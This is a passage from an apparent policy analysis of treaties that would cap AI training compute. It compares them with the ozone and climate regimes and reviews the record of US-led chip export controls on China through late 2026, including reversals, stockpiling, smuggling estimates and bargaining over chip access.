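Trade measures should be easier to apply to AI chips than to carbon. A few companies make the chips, customs officers can count them, and a member can ban exports of both chips and finished servers to an outsider. These export bans correspond to the first two Montreal bans, and a ban on AI services would correspond to the third. If an outsider trained a model in breach of the limit and sold access over the internet, members could block the company, but they could not tell from the model's answers how many operations its training had used.

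Isolation also hurts a country only if most of the market is inside the agreement. A chip coalition that included both superpowers could put the same pressure on a hesitant third country that the Montreal Protocol put on South Korea. The threat would be much weaker against a superpower that stayed out, as with the partial coalitions discussed earlier.

In terms of self-interest, a compute agreement looks more like Kyoto than the ozone treaty. Chatham House, the British policy institute, argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential models. No government has published a calculation like the American one for ozone, which found that the benefits of acting alone were many times the costs. The nearest equivalent is in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where each state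 pauses without trusting the other if a catastrophe would be damaging enough. Governments that expected that much damage would need little from a treaty, but neither Washington nor Beijing acts as if it expects it.

Another difference is that DuPont could replace one product with another, while a company that wants the most capable model has no equally good alternative to a larger training run. Drafters could reduce chipmakers' losses by letting them keep selling chips for running approved models. This would protect Nvidia's revenue better than a limit on all chips, but it would leave more hardware available for a breakout.

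Climate treaties can tolerate a major emitter's absence, but an agreement on AI compute will not have the same tolerance if a lead in AI can be decisive. UNEP estimates that five more years of world emissions at the current level would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). It also expects American emissions in 2030 to be almost 0.9 billion tonnes higher than under earlier policies, according to Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows How Killing Progress on Climate Pollution* (2026). Four years at that rate would add 3.6 billion tonnes, which would cause little more than a thousandth of a degree of warming at the same ratio of warming to emissions. UNEP's estimate for the American policy change is much larger because it runs to the end of the century. A later government could offset those four years by cutting an extra 0.36 billion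 tonnes a year for ten years.

A later government could not recall a model in the same way. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and a four-year term is nearly seven times that. If the United States left a compute agreement for one term, China would probably have to decide within months whether to resume development. By the time a new president rejoined, both countries might have trained models far beyond the old limit. They could agree on a new limit, but they could not return to the capabilities they had when the first one failed.

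A Paris-style compute agreement, in which each state chose and reported its own ceiling on training runs, would probably keep most of its members if one left. But a racing state could remain a member in good standing by choosing a ceiling it did not expect to reach. A Kyoto-style ceiling would require more of its members, but it would take effect only once states with a set share of the world's AI chips had joined. If that share were 90 per cent, any state with more than a tenth of the chips could delay the agreement and demand concessions for joining, as Russia did with Kyoto.

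Chatham House expects lasting rules for AI to come only after a crisis has made inaction worse than cooperation. The ozone case partly supports this, since British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, two years before the Montreal Protocol. But the negotiators largely set the hole aside because researchers still disagreed about its cause, and they agreed only to halve CFC use. In 1990, after the evidence against CFCs had become overwhelming, they agreed to end it. The cause of an AI disaster might also be disputed, and governments would want quite different rules depending on whether they blamed a careless company, a foreign attack or a flaw in all large models.

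## The record of chip export controls

No treaty governs AI compute, but since October 2022 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have limited China's access to advanced chips, the machines that make them, or both. These coordinated export controls are the closest thing to a working compute regime.

Chip export controls deny chips to China, which never agreed to them. The restraint is not mutual, because the United States has not limited its own training runs and the participating supplier countries give up only sales. The record of these controls is good evidence of whether suppliers stick to a common policy and how reliably the United States leads them. It is much weaker evidence of whether China would keep an agreement it had signed.

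### CoCom and Wassenaar

Western governments ran a similar regime for 45 years. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It had 16 members, according to a document in the Reagan Library (1987). The members had no treaty, made decisions by consensus, and enforced the rules through their own national laws.

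CoCom's members often disagreed. According to the Jamestown Foundation, after China entered the Korean War they applied stricter rules to it than to the Soviet Union, through a separate committee that CoCom absorbed in 1957. Britain announced in the same year that it would stop applying the extra restrictions, and others followed. A worse dispute began when the United States asked its allies to give up more than it was giving up itself. President Reagan lifted an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, but a year later he tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. European governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan dropped the sanctions within five months.

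Pressure on an ally worked better in the Toshiba–Kongsberg case. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with milling machines and control equipment that helped make its submarines quieter. Both had their governments' approval, but according to King's College London, they had understated what the equipment could do. Norway admitted the violation in early 1987. Japan did so by July, after several months of "foot-dragging", according to the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*.

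The US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban most imports from Toshiba, which could have cost the company up to $4 billion a year, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Congress passed a milder law in 1988. By then Japan had begun to increase the number of its export licence inspectors, from 40 to 62 and then to 103. But the response came years after the machines had arrived, and Japan had already accepted the rule that its company broke.

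CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members, including Russia but not China. The members need consensus to add a technology to the common control list, so Russia can block additions. Each member also decides for itself which exports to license, whereas under CoCom one member could veto another's sale. In 2022, with Russia at war in Ukraine, the United States therefore wrote its own rules for chips and asked the Netherlands and Japan to match them.

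### From October 2022 to late 2026

| Date | Decision | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| July–September 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict more tools | Tighter |
| October 2023 | US restricts chips that Nvidia had adapted to the first rules | Tighter |
| January 2025 | US issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter on paper |
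| April 2025 | US requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | US says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser in third countries |
| July 2025 | US promises licences for the H20 | Looser |
| January 2026 | US begins case-by-case licensing of the faster H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | US restricts computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad | Tighter |

The United States needed the Netherlands and Japan to join its export controls because their companies could have replaced American toolmakers in China. The Dutch had blocked sales to China of ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, since 2019. In 2023 they extended their controls to the best of its older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and Japan restricted exports of 23 kinds of equipment.

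In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted every country into tiers with different access to chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would replace the rule, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026, 18 months later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that, in the meantime, companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

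Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with the 2023 export rules. When the US government began requiring a licence to export it to China in April 2025, the company took a charge of about $4.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. Three months later US officials promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese officials then discouraged their own companies from buying the chip.

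The H200 followed a similar course. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. A January 2026 rule capped shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to American customers (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). It also required the chips to be tested in the United States, where they faced a 25 per cent tariff in transit. In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August China admitted a limited number under its own import licences (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips but gave no reason.

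Nobody has published a reliable count of the H200s that China received. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, or about 96,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 each. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At the same price, those would be worth $15 billion, so the figure is either too high or includes chips that Nvidia had not counted as sales. According to the same report, several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. The H200 has roughly the same peak speed as the H100, so 10,000 of them could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about ten months.

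The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides companies headquartered in China with more computing power than a threshold set by BIS. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100-class chip scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 such chips. At 40 per cent efficiency, they would take 39 days to perform 10^24 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The United States has therefore unilaterally imposed a limit on rented compute that is near the strict end of the treaty proposals.

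National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule may face a legal challenge, because BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was outside its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress for a law to cover such rentals.

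Congress was close to adding three more controls in early December. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century.

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.
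- The Chip Security Act would require a way of checking where exported AI chips are.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to match American controls on chipmaking tools.

### When the leader is the uncertain member

The coalition models discussed earlier cover what willing states should do about a state whose commitment is in doubt. In the chip controls, that state is the United States, which designed the controls and has the most power to enforce them. Counting from the first rules, the US government has made four changes to which Nvidia chips Chinese customers could legally buy, two that tightened the limits and two that loosened them.

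The changes came partly from disagreements within the American government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is an unusual statement from the agency that issues the controls, and WilmerHale reads it as a sign of a split. Meanwhile, the head of BIS had been pressing his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

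Some of the changes also had little to do with China's behaviour. The three bills had stalled for over a year, but within weeks of a controversy at Nvidia in November, they had support from leaders of both parties. A foreign government could hardly have predicted that, or prevented it through compliance.

Nvidia had lobbied the other way. In 2025, with White House support, it persuaded Congress to drop the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on AI chips. Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million opposing it. If his figure is right, that is about 0.2% of the $2.4 billion Nvidia earned from China in one quarter of 2026.

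Allies now have reason to ask why they should give up sales to China while the United States keeps its own. While American officials licensed the H200, Congress was drafting a law to make the Netherlands stop selling older chipmaking machines. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls, with a possible 90-day extension, before the United States applied its own rules to their companies. Dutch Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was working to ensure the bill "will not be passed" (Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The European Commission has also called on Congress to scrap it.

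The Dutch object to the US MATCH Act on commercial and legal grounds. ASML's finance chief warned that a full ban on servicing machines in China could cut its revenue by 14 or 15 per cent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). That would have been nearly €5 billion in 2025. Congress has since softened the ban to a licence requirement. The Dutch government also insists that it alone may decide what Dutch companies export, though it would accept case-by-case licensing.

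Washington probably can force the Netherlands to comply, because ASML's machines contain American parts. The Toshiba case suggests that threats can improve an ally's enforcement, but the pipeline dispute suggests they fail when allies think the country making them is exempting its own exporters. The MATCH Act looks more like the pipeline dispute in that respect, although the AI Overwatch Act would weaken the Dutch complaint by restricting American chips too.

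Forced alignment may also encourage foreign companies to avoid American parts. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls that after Congress put commercial satellites under arms export rules in 1998, foreign manufacturers advertised satellites without American components. He opposes the new bills and regrets voting for the 1998 law. But Europe already had capable satellite makers then, whereas ASML would need years to replace some of its American suppliers.

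### Stockpiles and leaks

Chinese chipmakers responded to the controls by buying machines while they could. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, which opposes the MATCH Act, reports that China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. China's share of ASML's sales has since fallen. Zhang puts it at 29.1 per cent for 2025, and IO+ puts it at 33 per cent. The figures may differ because one counts all sales and the other only machines. ASML expects the share to be about 20 per cent in 2026.

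A delay between announcing a control and enforcing it gives buyers time to stockpile. IO+ reports that two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have already stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. If the MATCH Act becomes law, its eight months of negotiation with allies will give buyers another chance to do the same. A compute agreement would face this problem on both sides, because each country could buy chips until the limit took effect.

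Smuggling is much harder to measure. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving. The low end is about the number of chips that one large Chinese internet company has reportedly obtained legally. One developer with all 140,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in three weeks.

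Nvidia insists that the diversion detected so far is insignificant next to the computing power China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Even if that is true, investigators have not found all of the diversion. Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the best-known investigation, says it complied with the law.

Governments can get better information if they demand it. An industry group that includes Nvidia had told Congress that the requirements of the Chip Security Act were untested and might be infeasible. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told reporters that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not confirm this, but in late November or early December, as scrutiny grew, it announced that some customers outside the United States must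 use its software for tracking processors' locations. A company's claim that verification is impossible should therefore carry little weight when verification loses the company money.

The bill may still produce weak checks. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism, and "periodic" audits would count as one. Rehman objects that inspectors need to arrive at random or on short notice, as they do at nuclear sites.

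Licences can also fail without any smuggling. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* relays a New York Times investigation that found the Commerce Department had approved dozens of buyers with ties to restricted companies. The listed address of one buyer, New Matrix, was an empty building. The reporters did not show that its chips went to a forbidden user, but the case suggests that officials had not checked very carefully. Customs data would record such a sale as legal trade.

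### Bargaining chips or broken promises

The reversals can be interpreted as evidence that Washington will trade controls for something it wants, so offering chip access could help secure a wider agreement on compute. Another interpretation is that China and US allies have learned from the reversals that an American promise about chips may last only a few months.

There is good evidence that the two governments have eased controls in return for each other's concessions. When the United States promised licences for the H20 in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. A clearer exchange came that autumn. In September BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, and in November it suspended the extension for a year. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January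 10, 2027* (2026), China suspended its restrictions on rare-earth exports in return.

That exchange lasted its full year, and in November 2026 both sides renewed their suspensions for two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the American suspension to 10 January 2027. China did the same for 16 American companies and organisations that it had barred from buying some goods, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Each government could withdraw its suspension if the other did, which helps to explain why neither cheated.

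A country should give up less for a concession that may not last. Suppose access to a chip is worth 1 a year to China, and a payoff next year is worth 0.9 times the same payoff now. Permanent access is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. After the first rules, Washington twice banned a chip that Chinese customers were already buying, in October 2023 and April 2025. Two bans in just over four years suggest a chance of roughly 40 per cent in any one year. If a ban is permanent, access is worth only 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.6), or about 2.2. Two events are far too few for a real estimate, but the example shows that both readings can be true. Washington can still trade access to chips for concessions, but it may get about a fifth of what it would if its commitments were reliable.

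China's behaviour only partly fits the discounting reading. China stockpiled DUV machines, as a buyer would if it expected to be cut off. But it also limited imports of H200 chips, and a buyer with that fear should have taken as many as it could get, since Washington cannot recall a chip after delivery. Protecting Chinese chipmakers from competition explains the limits better than distrust does, although Chinese officials may also have worried about depending on Nvidia's software.

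If Congress passes the three bills, China will have to decide by 10 January whether to extend its suspensions anyway. An extension would suggest that Beijing still sees value in trading with the president, even when Congress tightens the rules. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, sees Trump as Xi's "best option" for halting new controls, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Letting the suspensions lapse could mean that China no longer trusts American promises, or that it is simply retaliating.

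The terms China asks for would be stronger evidence of whether American unreliability is the main obstacle. A government that doubts American promises should demand delivery in advance, or a law that the next president cannot undo, as Iran did in 2021 and 2022. It should also offer much more for permanent access than for another year's licence. If Chinese negotiators offered about the same for both, unreliability would not be the main obstacle. No public record of the talks shows what they have asked for. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage, which suggests that they see some controls as threats made to win concessions.

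The controls that are easiest to trade away in negotiations are also the easiest to reimpose. BIS could suspend the affiliates rule within weeks because it did not need a vote in Congress, and it could restore the rule just as quickly. A ban written into law would reassure allies that the United States was giving up sales too, but a president could not offer Blackwell chips to China during the 18 months of the AI Overwatch Act unless the final text allowed it. If Congress wants the controls to support a later agreement, it could write into the law that a restriction will be lifted when inspectors confirm that China has met stated conditions.

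### What Chinese chips change

China was trying to make its own chips long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014 and added a third round of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, in May 2024. The controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from domestic suppliers. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that local companies' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

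Townhall reports, without citing a source, that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. This is weak evidence, but it is the best available figure for Chinese AI chips. If each chip had half the speed of an H100, these chips could handle about ten simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations, each lasting 100 days. Developers could do less than this in practice, because many of the chips serve existing models and large clusters of them may be less efficient. But if the figure is even roughly right, China no longer depends on foreign suppliers to train a large model.

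Export controls still affect how cheaply and how well China can make chips. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, uses DUV machines to make processors that its foreign competitors make with EUV machines. Industry insiders estimate that about 40 per cent of the chips on each of its advanced wafers are usable, compared with the usual 80, so it needs twice as many wafers for the same output. A Bernstein analyst thinks Chinese companies cannot make their circuits any smaller with the tools they have. The EUV ban has been in force since 2019, longer than any other control described here, and has probably had the greatest effect. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine that had not yet produced working chips.

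When China imported nearly all its advanced chips, outsiders could roughly estimate the total from Nvidia's sales records. They cannot count Huawei's chips that way, so a later agreement would have to give inspectors access to Chinese factories. Few factories can make such chips, which would help. Inspectors would have to count finished chips at the plants that test and package them, because the share of chips on a wafer that work can vary widely. If 100,000 wafers had room for 60 chips each, they could produce 2.4 million chips at a yield of 40 per cent or 4.8 million at 80 per cent.

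The rewards for joining would also change. The slow trade in H200s suggests that access to second-tier American chips is losing its value, but Chinese chip factories still depend on foreign machines, parts and repairs. IO+ reports that the factories' yields would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. Servicing could be a better reward than chips, because suppliers provide it continuously and could stop if China broke the agreement.

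If Washington restricts the servicing of ASML's machines in China now, as the MATCH Act would allow, it may have less to offer in later negotiations on a compute limit. A lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times expects that a Chinese company would take over the machines, hire ASML's local staff and learn from them. The Dutch and American governments would then have lost one of their best means of persuasion before the negotiations began.

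As China gets better at making chips, access to American ones is worth less to it in a deal, so the United States has reason to bargain early and China has reason to wait. But the same progress makes it harder for the United States to hold China back just by denying it chips. Once China can equip its own large data centres, outsiders can limit its training runs only with its consent, and American officials who now prefer export controls would have more reason to consider a limit that also binds American companies.
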